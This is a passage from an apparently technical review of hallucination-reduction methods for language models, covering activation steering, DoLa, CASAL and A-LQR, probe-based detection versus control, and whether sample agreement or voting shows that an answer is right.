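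$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h_j^{-}.$$

During generation, the program replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for true answers and (1, 2) for false ones. The vector is then (2, −1), and with $\alpha = 0.5$ an activation of (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). In Llama 2 7B, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

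The weights $\theta$ of a linear probe can also serve as the steering vector. The probe computes $\theta \cdot h$, a weighted sum of the activations $h$, and turns it into a probability that the answer is true.

Subtracting averages removes what the two groups share but keeps every systematic difference between them. If the true answers in the examples are longer, or more often about medicine, the vector also pushes towards long or medical text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten concepts unrelated to truth. When about 90% of the examples came from one topic, the score of a vector built from averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector pointed almost in the direction of the topic. The paper's remedy keeps only the part of the vector along which the target examples vary more than the others do. With the same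 skewed examples, it scored 0.543.

A fixed vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any of them. It can only shift the network toward another answer it already represents, or change how likely the network is to answer at all.

### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues edit the outputs of attention heads. Each head's output goes into the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. Their method has six steps.

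1. They turned the questions of TruthfulQA into 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer, each labelled true or false.
2. They ran LLaMA-7B on every pair and recorded each head's output at the last token.
3. They trained one probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, and the best was right 83.3% of the time.
4. They selected the heads whose probes were most accurate, 48 of them in the main setting.
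5. For each selected head they computed the difference between the averages for true and false answers, and measured how much the activations usually vary in that direction.
6. While the model writes, the program adds a push in that direction to the output of each selected head, and repeats this for every new token.

With $o_k$ for the ordinary output of selected head number $k$, the edited output is

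$$o_k' = o_k + \alpha\, s_k\, d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the direction, $s_k$ the usual variation along it and $\alpha$ the strength. The layer then adds the edited outputs to the residual stream in the usual way, and heads outside the selection stay as they are. Because the added vector never changes, one can also store it in the model's weights, and the edited model then runs as fast as the original.

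The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by always replying "I have no comment". Li and colleagues also measured cross-entropy on ordinary web text, which rises when the model gets worse at predicting the next token.

| Direction of the push | True and informative | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5% | 2.16 |
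| Random | 31.2% | 2.19 |
| Weights of the probe | 34.8% | 2.21 |
| Difference of averages | 42.3% | 2.41 |

Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect, so the gain depends on the direction. The intervention also made the model substantially worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy, rose from about 8.7 to 11.1, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 11 equally likely tokens instead of nine. Stronger pushes made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, and beyond a certain strength the combined score fell. Editing every head instead of a selection reached only 35.4%.

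These results are from 2023, on a model that was weak even then, and a text-only method did better in the same paper. When Li and colleagues allowed each method to use 5% of the questions, putting them in the prompt as worked examples scored 49.5%, the intervention scored 43.5%, and the two together scored 51.4%. The intervention helped more on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, where it raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

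The same directions also raised accuracy somewhat on other tests, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. But those two tests only measured whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than a plausible wrong one, and a model may do that and still write something else.

### DoLa, which reads the layers but leaves them alone

DoLa is also meant to use information that ordinary decoding leaves unused, but it changes only the token scores. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) looked at what LLaMA-7B would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. The prediction settles by the middle layers for words like "was" and "the", but it keeps changing until near the end for names and dates, perhaps because the late layers add factual knowledge. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is about equally probable at every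 layer, while "Olympia" gains probability in the later ones.

For each new token, DoLa computes probabilities from the last layer, $q_N$, and from a set of earlier layers. It picks the earlier layer $M$ whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's and gives token $w$ the score

$$s(w) = \log\frac{q_N(w)}{q_M(w)}.$$

In an invented example, the probability of "Seattle" rises from 40% at the early layer to 45% at the last, and that of "Olympia" rises from 10% to 35%. Greedy decoding picks "Seattle". DoLa gives "Seattle" a score of 0.12 and "Olympia" a score of 1.25, so it picks "Olympia". DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability at the last layer, to avoid promoting absurd words whose probability rises from almost nothing to very little.

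As Huang notes, a wrong token can also gain probability, and DoLa would then promote it. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa can't correct misinformation the model learned in training.

On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the combined score by 12 to 17 points on four sizes of LLaMA. The smallest model went from 26.9% to 40.8%, close to the 43.5% for Inference-Time Intervention, without training any probes. Decoding took only 1% to 8% longer. However, the largest gain, from 31.7% to 49.1% on the 33-billion-parameter model, came from declining to answer less often. The share of "I have no comment" replies fell from 38.1% to 8.2%, while the share of true answers also fell, from 62.5% to 56.4%. For instance, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the original model declined to comment, but with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide. This change raises the combined score, but a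 user worried about hallucinations might prefer the original model.

### Where and when to intervene

In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) used the same questions to compare several ways of applying a steering vector. They tested Llama 2 7B and kept only questions that it answered correctly in at least four of five samples, since a steering vector adds no knowledge.

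One test gave the model passages that contradicted its memory. A passage might state that a human cell has 2 chromosomes, and the model had to answer "2" instead of the correct 46. This measures faithfulness to the passage, so a successful edit makes the answer factually wrong. The other test used no passages and began each prompt with three wrongly answered questions, such as one naming helium as the element with the symbol H. These misled the model into errors on questions it could otherwise answer.

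The researchers edited different components and compared fixed intervention, which applies the same edit to every question, with conditional intervention, which edits a component only when a probe there predicts a hallucination. (They call the conditional kind dynamic.)

| Edited component | Kind of intervention | Prefers the passage's answer | Writes the passage's answer | Perplexity, passage test | Writes the right answer, no passage | Perplexity, no passage |
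|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% | 8.3% | 8.4 | 49.4% | 8.4 |
| Attention | Fixed | 65.3% | 23.0% | 9.0 | 57.0% | 8.3 |
| | Conditional | 65.0% | 20.3% | 11.0 | 55.6% | 8.4 |
| Residual stream | Fixed | 81.3% | 0.5% | 2,465 | 13.9% | 86.1 |
| | Conditional | 59.3% | 13.9% | 59.3 | 62.2% | 8.5 |

A fixed edit to the residual stream had the best result on preference, which compares how highly the model ranks the two possible answers. But the edit made the model almost useless. The model wrote the desired answer in 0.5% of cases, and its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose to 2,465. Inference-Time Intervention's gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA were found with the same kind of measure, so they are weak evidence about what the model would write.

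Attention was the safest place to edit. Both kinds of intervention improved the answers there and left perplexity nearly unchanged when there was no passage. But the best result without a passage came from a conditional edit to the residual stream. The residual stream carries everything the network has computed so far, so editing it for every question probably disturbs much more than the tendency to err. Edits to the feed-forward network, the remaining component of each layer, brought little or no benefit.

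Simhi and colleagues also tested when to record the activations used to build the vector. Most earlier methods, including Inference-Time Intervention, record them after the model has read a complete answer, although the edit has to work before an answer exists. On the passage test, vectors recorded before the answer did about as well on preference as those recorded after it, and better on generated text and perplexity. All these experiments used one base model and one fine-tuned version of it. The researchers varied one setting at a time, so other combinations might do better.

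*FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for conditional intervention. Before the model writes anything, a small classifier uses the activations for the question to predict whether the answer will be wrong. If it predicts a wrong answer, a second small network computes an adjustment for that particular question, instead of applying a fixed steering vector. This second network was trained on activations that the model produces when the right answer follows the question. The system adds 1.2% to decoding time on average.

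The classifier was more than 70% accurate on sets with about as many right as wrong answers. This accuracy is well above chance, but it is less useful for a model that rarely errs. If the model is right on 90 of 100 questions and the classifier is 70% accurate on right and wrong answers alike, the system will edit 27 answers that would have been right and 7 that would have been wrong.

Alnuhait and colleagues report that GPT-4o judged the edited outputs 34.4% more factual on average. They used a judge because exact matching with the reference answer missed partial improvements, such as changing "2025" to "May" when the right answer is "May 2024". Some of the gain therefore comes from answers that are better but still incomplete.

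### Training the correction into the model

A steering vector can also serve as a training target. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used one to train a model to decline questions it can't answer.

1. The model answers each question ten times. If at least seven answers are right, the question counts as known. If at least seven are wrong, it counts as unknown.
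2. The researchers average the activations at the end of the known questions and of the unknown ones, and take the difference.
3. For each question, they compute a target by pushing its activation further in the direction of its own group.
4. They train part of a single layer until its activations come close to the targets, and put the new weights back into the model.

CASAL's training minimises the average of $\|t(x) - a(x)\|^2$, where $a(x)$ is the activation on question $x$ and $t(x)$ is its target. The trained model's activations need no editing while it writes, so CASAL is strictly a form of fine-tuning. It did as well with 640 training examples as standard fine-tuning methods did with 12,800.

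Yang and colleagues report that CASAL reduces hallucination by 30% to 40%, measured as the share of unknown questions that the model tries to answer. CASAL therefore reduces guessing but doesn't supply the missing answers, so its repair rate is zero by design, like that of the conformal filter that removes doubtful claims.

Such a method must also preserve performance on known questions, which it did on two of the three question sets. On the third, PopQA, the refusal rate for known questions rose from 18.2% to 19.9%, and accuracy fell from 91.1% to 85.1%. The accuracy figures apparently cover only answered questions, since refusals and accuracy add up to more than 100%. If so, the model answered about 75% of the known PopQA questions correctly before training and 68% after it. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning tests hardly changed. The evaluation leaves out questions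 that the model gets right four to six times in ten, for which deciding whether to answer is hardest.

### Higher truthfulness scores and what they cost

Newer steering methods reach much higher scores on TruthfulQA than those of 2023. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, borrow a technique from control engineering. Their method, A-LQR, measures how strongly the activation at each layer already points in the truthful direction and pushes only as far as needed to reach a target. It also estimates how each layer will pass a push on to the next, so that it can use smaller pushes overall. With $v_k$ for the direction at layer $k$, $z_k$ for the activation, $\beta_k^*$ for the target and $K_k$ for a matrix computed in advance, the push is

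$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k \cdot z_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

The push shrinks to zero as the activation reaches its target, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount regardless.

Skifstad and colleagues compared A-LQR with several earlier methods, including Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) and the recent ODESteer. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

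| Model | Steering | True and informative on TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 48.6% | 51.9% |
| | ITI | 47.5% | 54.0% |
| | ODESteer | 63.5% | 52.9% |
| | A-LQR | 67.8% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 46.2% | 64.7% |
| | ITI | 53.2% | 67.2% |
| | ODESteer | 62.4% | 59.6% |
| | A-LQR | 63.6% | 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | None | 53.2% | 78.8% |
| | ITI | 57.0% | 79.0% |
| | ODESteer | 71.6% | 78.1% |
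| | A-LQR | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | None | 55.3% | 82.8% |
| | ITI | 53.2% | 83.0% |
| | A-LQR | 84.7% | 75.4% |

On the largest of these models, A-LQR raised the TruthfulQA score by 29 points but lowered the score on MMLU, which consists largely of factual exam questions, by 7. Li and colleagues themselves warned that TruthfulQA covers only one aspect of truth, the avoidance of common misconceptions. Both changes would make sense if the direction stood for something like distrust of familiar claims.

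The loss on MMLU can be avoided or kept small. Llama-3-8B gained 17 points with A-LQR and lost none on MMLU, and Qwen-2.5-14B gained 18 points with ODESteer and lost less than one. Skifstad and colleagues tuned each method for its main score and checked MMLU only afterwards, so a weaker setting might have reduced the loss. ITI barely changed the scores of the two Qwen models, so its original gains on LLaMA are a poor guide to its effect on later models.

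On the same test, the refined vector of Xenos and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B from 51.8% to 80.3% and Gemma-2-9B from 79.5% to 92.2%. A short instruction in the prompt raised the first model to 58.7% and lowered the second to 71.9%. Steering therefore beat prompting, the opposite of the 2023 result, although only the 2023 prompts contained worked examples.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested a range of steering methods on two models and measured both the intended change and side effects. No activation steering method had a better trade-off than prompting. Some had stronger effects, but always with more side effects. Steering was still useful where a user wanted a strong effect and accepted the side effects, because its strength is easy to adjust. The study covers steering in general, so steering for truthfulness may have a better trade-off than average.

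### Setting a limit on the damage

Setting a limit on acceptable damage in advance could prevent such losses. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried this with plain steering vectors on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj steered seven behaviours, including hallucination, both up and down, which gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. For each combination, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three tests of general ability within the limit, then repeated all the measurements on new questions. A setting "survived" if the effect was still there and the losses were still within the limit.

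| Largest loss allowed | Combinations with a usable setting | Settings that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The steering effects were almost as large on new questions as on the old ones (0.124 against 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1), and random vectors of the same size had practically no effect. Most failures occurred because the loss of ability exceeded the limit on new questions. The low survival rate at 1 point may partly reflect noise, because Raj required even the pessimistic end of the confidence interval to stay within the limit.

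Other abilities got worse even when the intervention stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The mathematics test used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. A developer would still have to test every ability that matters to the users.

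For hallucination, steering shifted the model's choices between two given answers in the main experiment. The same vectors also produced the intended change in seven of eight cases on two-way questions from TruthfulQA. The effect disappeared when the models wrote freely. A judge model rated hallucination from 0 to 4, and the average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering against hallucination did not reduce it and may have made it slightly worse. This test had only 24 prompts per model, and nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ones. But the failure resembles the one that Simhi and colleagues found when an edit improved the ranking of answers and ruined the text.

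### Why detection does not prove control

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether, when a probe can predict an error from a model's activations, pushing those activations the other way prevents it. They used medical questions with three medical models and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B. Their probes detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. They then steered the neurons most closely linked to hallucination, and also steered along two directions that separated right answers from wrong ones. For comparison, they steered random neurons and unrelated directions.

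Steering the selected neurons changed the output slightly, by 0.012 on the study's scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Stronger steering did not make correct answers more or less likely. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 16 combinations of model and question set showed a significant advantage for targeted steering. Some of these tests included fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and could easily have missed an effect, but the larger sets, with plenty of errors, showed no advantage either.

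Several explanations are possible, and they apply beyond medicine. First, a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies errors, such as the difficulty of the question. A model is more likely to be wrong about an obscure drug than a common one, so a probe that detects obscure drugs will predict errors quite well. But pushing the activations towards "common drug" doesn't give the model the missing fact.

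The detection scores in this study suggest that something like this happened. They pool four question sets with very different error rates. The medical model Meditron-7B was wrong on 74% of the questions in one exam set and 5% in a set of research questions. Ranking questions only by their set's error rate would give an AUROC of about 0.77 for Meditron-7B and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA-7B, another medical model. The probes scored 0.80 and 0.77, so they may have detected little more than the type of question. Within the two exam sets, detectors for Meditron-7B reached only 0.61 and 0.58. Llama-3.1-8B is a better test because its probe scored 0.86, compared with about 0.67 from the question set alone. Targeted steering had no significant advantage for that model either, so pooling can't be the whole explanation.

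Redundancy may be another reason. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that used 500 random neurons scored 0.859, almost the same as the best probe at 0.863. If the information is spread over so many neurons, later layers can still read it from the others after an edit changes a few. Or the later layers may never use the information, in which case changing it has no effect on the answer.

A probe can't reveal whether the edit worked, either. If a linear probe computes $\theta \cdot h$, then after the edit it computes

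$$\theta \cdot (h + \alpha v) = \theta \cdot h + \alpha\,(\theta \cdot v).$$

The probe's reading changes by $\alpha\,(\theta \cdot v)$ whatever the model goes on to write. Some push will always make the probe classify the answer as true, even if the answer stays just as wrong. Testing whether a push works therefore requires checking the text the model writes, preferably against text written under random pushes of the same size.

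The best direction for detection may also differ from the best one for control. Li and colleagues raised the score by about 4 points when they shifted activations along the probe's weights, which were trained to separate true from false, and by about 12 when they used the cruder difference of averages. Huang therefore treats a representation that predicts truth as only a candidate for intervention.

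Vankadaru and colleagues edited one layer at a time, mainly the one where detection worked best, and restricted the length of the answers, so their result doesn't rule out that editing several layers could work. A-LQR changes activations at every layer and clearly changes answers on TruthfulQA. But TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, where the model has often learned both the popular error and the correction. Many medical questions require a specific fact that the model may never have learned, and changing its activations can't supply a missing fact.

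## Does the model already hold the right answer?

Voting and steering can help when a model that answered wrongly can produce the right answer under other conditions. If the model lacks the fact, only outside evidence can correct the error. The disagreement over these methods is therefore partly about which kind of error is more common.

### The argument and its premises

The case for evidence-based editing rests on four premises.

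1. Voting picks from the sampled answers, so a right answer that never appears among them can't win.
2. A steering vector is the same for every question and contains no particular fact, so the right answer has to come from the model's weights or its prompt.
3. Some wrong answers concern facts that the model can't produce.
4. A search can find some of those facts, and an editor can write them into the text.

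Editing can therefore repair some errors that voting and steering can't, but we can't infer from this how many it repairs or how many right answers it makes wrong.

The first premise is true by definition for ordinary voting, which can only choose among the sampled answers. Integrative Decoding and progressive hints can produce an answer that was in none of the samples, but it still comes from the same model.

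The second premise is also true, but it doesn't make steering and voting equivalent. Activations may contain signs of an answer that the model never writes, so steering might bring out an answer that would never appear among the samples voting chooses from. The fourth premise fails whenever the search finds nothing useful or the editor misreads what it finds.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Researchers can't look up a fact in a model's weights, so they have to infer from its answers whether the fact is there, and those answers depend on how they ask the question.

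### Sorting questions with five samples

For their steering experiments, Simhi and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and counted how many matched the reference.

| Right answers out of five | What the model is taken to know | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know the answer | Outside evidence or more training |
| 1 to 3 | Unsettled: the right answer is one of several candidates | Declining to answer |
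| 4 or 5 | Knows the answer | Changing the activations |

They thought that steering might work on the unsettled questions but probably wouldn't. Voting sometimes will, because the right answer needs only a plurality.

Five samples sort questions only roughly. If a model has a 20% chance of giving the right answer on each draw, it will miss all five times with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%, and the question will count as unknown. If the chance is 60%, the question will still count as known about 34% of the time.

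Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, made the test stricter. They took one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5. A fact counted as known only if all six answers were right and as unknown only if none were, and they left out everything in between. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, report the resulting shares for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, about two thirds of the answers counted as known and about 30% as unknown. On Natural Questions, which comes from real search queries, about a third counted as known and over 60% as unknown. Only 3% to 5% of the questions fell in between.

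### Prompts that make a model miss what it knows

To study errors on known facts, the researchers had to provoke such errors. They first used the prompts described earlier, which begin with three wrongly answered questions. In the first version of the experiment, the prompt labelled the false answers "wrong answer", so the model may have made some of its errors just by following the label.

In the stricter 2024 study, the false examples made the models miss 11% to 24% of the facts they had just given correctly six times out of six. Harmless prompts also caused errors. With an instruction to be truthful, the models missed 4% to 12% of known facts. Llama-3.1-8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the neutral prompt, but the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. (The truthful prompt contained one worked example and the neutral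 prompt three, so the instruction may not be the cause.)

This matters for voting because the researchers measure knowledge under a neutral prompt, whereas a voting program normally samples under the user's actual prompt. Suppose a model gives the right name 90% of the time under a neutral prompt, but only 20% of the time after a misleading introduction that draws it to one particular wrong name. With five samples, the right name gets at least three votes 99% of the time under the neutral prompt and 6% of the time under the misleading one. The sorting would label this fact as known, yet voting would make the error more likely, and taking more samples would not help.

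The obvious remedy is to change the prompt. Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually despite any problems in the text. This repaired 9% to 51% of the errors on facts the model knew, depending on the model and the prompt that had caused the errors, but only 1% to 3% of the errors on facts it didn't know. A program could go further and restate the question in a clean prompt before taking a vote. Post-editing is less exposed to a misleading prompt because the editor can compare the finished text with evidence without reading the prompt.

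### Confident errors on known facts

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is uncertain when it answers a question wrongly despite knowing the answer. They selected facts that the model gave correctly six times out of six, then asked again after one of two introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a weak student named Bob only has to pass a test. They measured how certain the model was of each wrong answer, using the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

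With the certainty threshold set where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above it. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book with a probability of 0.99, although it had named the publisher, Scholastic, under the neutral prompt. Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors than the base models. A system that declines to answer only when the model is uncertain will let such errors through. Of the three warning signals in the study, disagreement between samples missed the most.

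Confident errors were still rare among all known facts. With the child's introduction, base Mistral missed 691 of about 19,600 known trivia facts. Roughly a fifth of these errors, or about seven per 1,000 known facts, had a token probability above the threshold.

Some of the errors may not be errors. In one of the paper's six examples, the reference answer for the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space* is June Lockhart. The model's answer, counted as a hallucination, was Molly Parker, who played the mother in the remake. In another example, the model answered "species richness" for a measure of the number of species in an area, which is arguably better than the reference answer, "biodiversity". The researchers had removed up to 45% of the apparent errors to exclude cases like these, but some evidently remained.

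The two introductions produced the same confident errors more often than chance would predict, so these errors were not just noise. But of all the errors made under either introduction, confident or not, only 30% to 50% occurred under both. Asking in a different way would therefore have avoided many of them.

### Errors that survive rewording

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested how often changing the prompt changes the answer. They gave 16 open models eight sets of multiple-choice or true-false questions, with 10 to 50 versions of each prompt. Depending on the question set, the versions differed in the worked examples, the order of the options or the wording.

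Overall accuracy hardly changed, but individual answers did. On Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, Llama2-13B-Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy across the versions, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, but changed its answer at least once on 60.5% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, and changed its answer on only 31.0%.

To separate stable answers from unstable ones, Ganesh and colleagues computed the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a prompt lead to the same choice. If $f_a$ is the share of versions that lead to option $a$, this is

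$$\text{agreement} = \sum_a f_a^2,$$

and an answer counts as stable if the result is at least 0.8. With 20 versions, an answer given 18 times is stable (0.82 if the other two agree with each other), and an answer given 17 times is not.

Most errors on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, were stable. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Most errors on Med-HALT changed with the prompt, but some were stable and dangerous. When asked about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, the model chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, whatever the order of the options.

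A model may repeat the same error and still know the right answer. For example, a model that always names Rosa Parks may be able to say what Claudette Colvin did if asked about her directly. Varied answers don't show that the model knows the right one, even if one of them is correct, because a model that guesses at random among five options will pick the right one at least once in 20 tries about 99% of the time.

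When the researchers in this study added Wikipedia passages to the prompt, many of the model's errors became stable right answers. Some stable errors became unstable, however, because rewording a question changed which passages the search found. A post-editor that searches the web could have the same problem.

### Stored facts that the model fails to recall

A further objection to the label "does not know" is that a model may have stored a fact and still fail to recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article's text up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model had to say where the band Oasis played its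 first gig, and also which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those.

When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. None of the facts required several steps of inference, so the reasoning probably helped the models find the facts rather than work them out. If so, a model that gave zero right answers out of five may only have needed more reasoning or a different prompt.

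The result has limits. The share of stored facts is probably much lower for company records, recent events or obscure specialist topics than for Wikipedia, which is a likely source of training data. The text before a fact can also help a model guess it, although Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out guessable facts. The test for knowing is demanding, because a fact counts as known only if the model passes all four questions.

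### A ledger of 100 wrong answers

An invented example shows how much the mix of errors matters. Suppose a model has given 100 wrong answers, and sorting them with five samples under a neutral prompt gives 30 known facts, 20 unsettled and 50 unknown. If a post-editor finds the right evidence in 70% of cases and uses it correctly in 80% of those, it repairs $100 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 56$ errors. The limits for voting and steering in the table assume the sorting is exact, so the model can't produce any of the 50 unknown facts.

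| Method | Known (30) | Unsettled (20) | Unknown (50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, at most | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Steering, at most | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Post-editing, at the assumed rates | 17 | 11 | 28 | 56 |

The totals are less comparable than they look, because 50 is the most that voting or steering could repair if it never failed, whereas 56 already allows for failures. A perfect search and editor would repair all 100. Voting would reach 50 only if the right answer were the most frequent one on every known or unsettled question, under the prompt actually in use. If a misleading prompt had corrupted the votes on 20 of the 30 known facts, voting could repair at most 30.

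In practice, steering falls far below its limit. In *HACK*, it corrected an average of about 17% of the errors on known facts, which would be five of the 30. It also corrected about 6% of the errors on supposedly unknown facts, which would be three of the 50 instead of the zero in the table. These corrections probably occur because the sorting labels some facts unknown that the model can still produce.

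Post-editing may also fall short of the assumed 80%, since the editor has to notice an error before it can correct it. In the heart guidelines study described earlier, a single run flagged at most 41% of the known errors. An editor with that detection rate could repair at most 41 of the 100.

At the assumed rates, post-editing repairs more errors than the other methods could at best when errors on known and unsettled facts make up less than 56% of the total. For small models, the share is probably much lower. Llama-3.1-8B held the answers to 66% of the TriviaQA questions but got about 5% of those wrong under realistic prompts, which is 3.4 errors per 100 questions. It lacked the answers to another 30.6 of every 100. If it also got half of the unsettled questions wrong, about 10% of its errors concerned known facts and 5% concerned unsettled ones, so voting could correct at most about 15%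 of its errors.

Leading models are harder to classify. In the Wikipedia test, more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors concerned facts it had stored but failed to recall, so a count of five samples would label many of these facts "unknown", and voting would correct few of the errors. Steering might correct some, but only OpenAI could try it, because it doesn't publish the model's weights.

### Repair rates for each kind of error

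Published repair rates, split by what the model knew beforehand, would settle much of this question. Researchers would first sort questions by what the model knows under a neutral prompt, with and without reasoning. They would then run voting, steering and post-editing on the same wrong answers, and on right answers to measure the harm rate.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, come closest. They retested 14 existing methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions without any source text. They called an error recoverable if at least one rewording, instruction or sampling setting led to the right answer. An error was persistent if none did and the model never expressed doubt. (Their terms are "semantic illusion" and "confabulation", which is confusing because Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation"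 for errors that change from one draw to the next.)

Methods based on the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they had flagged, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. Methods that add outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors, which supports the argument for using outside evidence. However, 20% is far below the 56% assumed in the ledger, and these methods also did better on recoverable errors than on persistent ones.

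Some of the recoverable errors were probably lucky guesses. The typical recoverable question was answered correctly on only 13% to 17% of its 30 rewordings. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing right each time, and the guesses are independent, it has a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten rewordings. Adding more rewordings can only move errors from persistent to recoverable, so the label depends partly on how many rewordings the researchers try.

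The model may be able to avoid many of the persistent errors without being given any evidence. These errors made up 36% of the wrong answers when every instruction asked for an answer, but 4% when one instruction allowed the model to say "I don't know". A question was reclassified if the model admitted doubt under even one condition, so a model in ordinary use would decline less often than these figures suggest.

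Kim and colleagues did not compare majority voting, steering vectors and post-editing with one another. Of the 91 papers on hallucination they reviewed, 50 did not report whether the errors persisted under different prompts, and so lacked the information needed to sort their errors.

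## Does agreement between samples show that an answer is right?

A vote among samples returns the right answer only if that answer comes up more often than every wrong one. Voting therefore works well when a model's errors are spread over many different answers. Critics object that the errors often fall on the same answer, because all the samples come from one model with the same training data and misconceptions.

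A model may give the same answer ten times because the answer is true, or because a common mistake appears throughout its training data. Taking more samples doesn't solve this problem, because if the model's most likely answer is wrong, that answer wins the vote even more reliably. The more often wrong answers coincide, the weaker agreement is as evidence.

### Errors that recur in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats on every sample. They take the model's greedy answer and draw 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 samples have the same meaning as it, they call the error self-consistent, and otherwise they call it inconsistent. They used trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ, so their results are mostly about facts.

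This definition is strict because all 15 samples must give the same wrong answer for an error to count as self-consistent. If a model gives the same wrong name 90% of the time, all 15 samples will contain that name with probability $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%, so the error will usually count as inconsistent. A vote would still return the wrong name almost every time, so voting fails on some inconsistent errors as well as the self-consistent ones.

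Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. These models date from 2024, so the trend may not continue in current ones.

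The researchers then tested how well several detectors separate each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for answers by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | SciQ, self-consistent errors | SciQ, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
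| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

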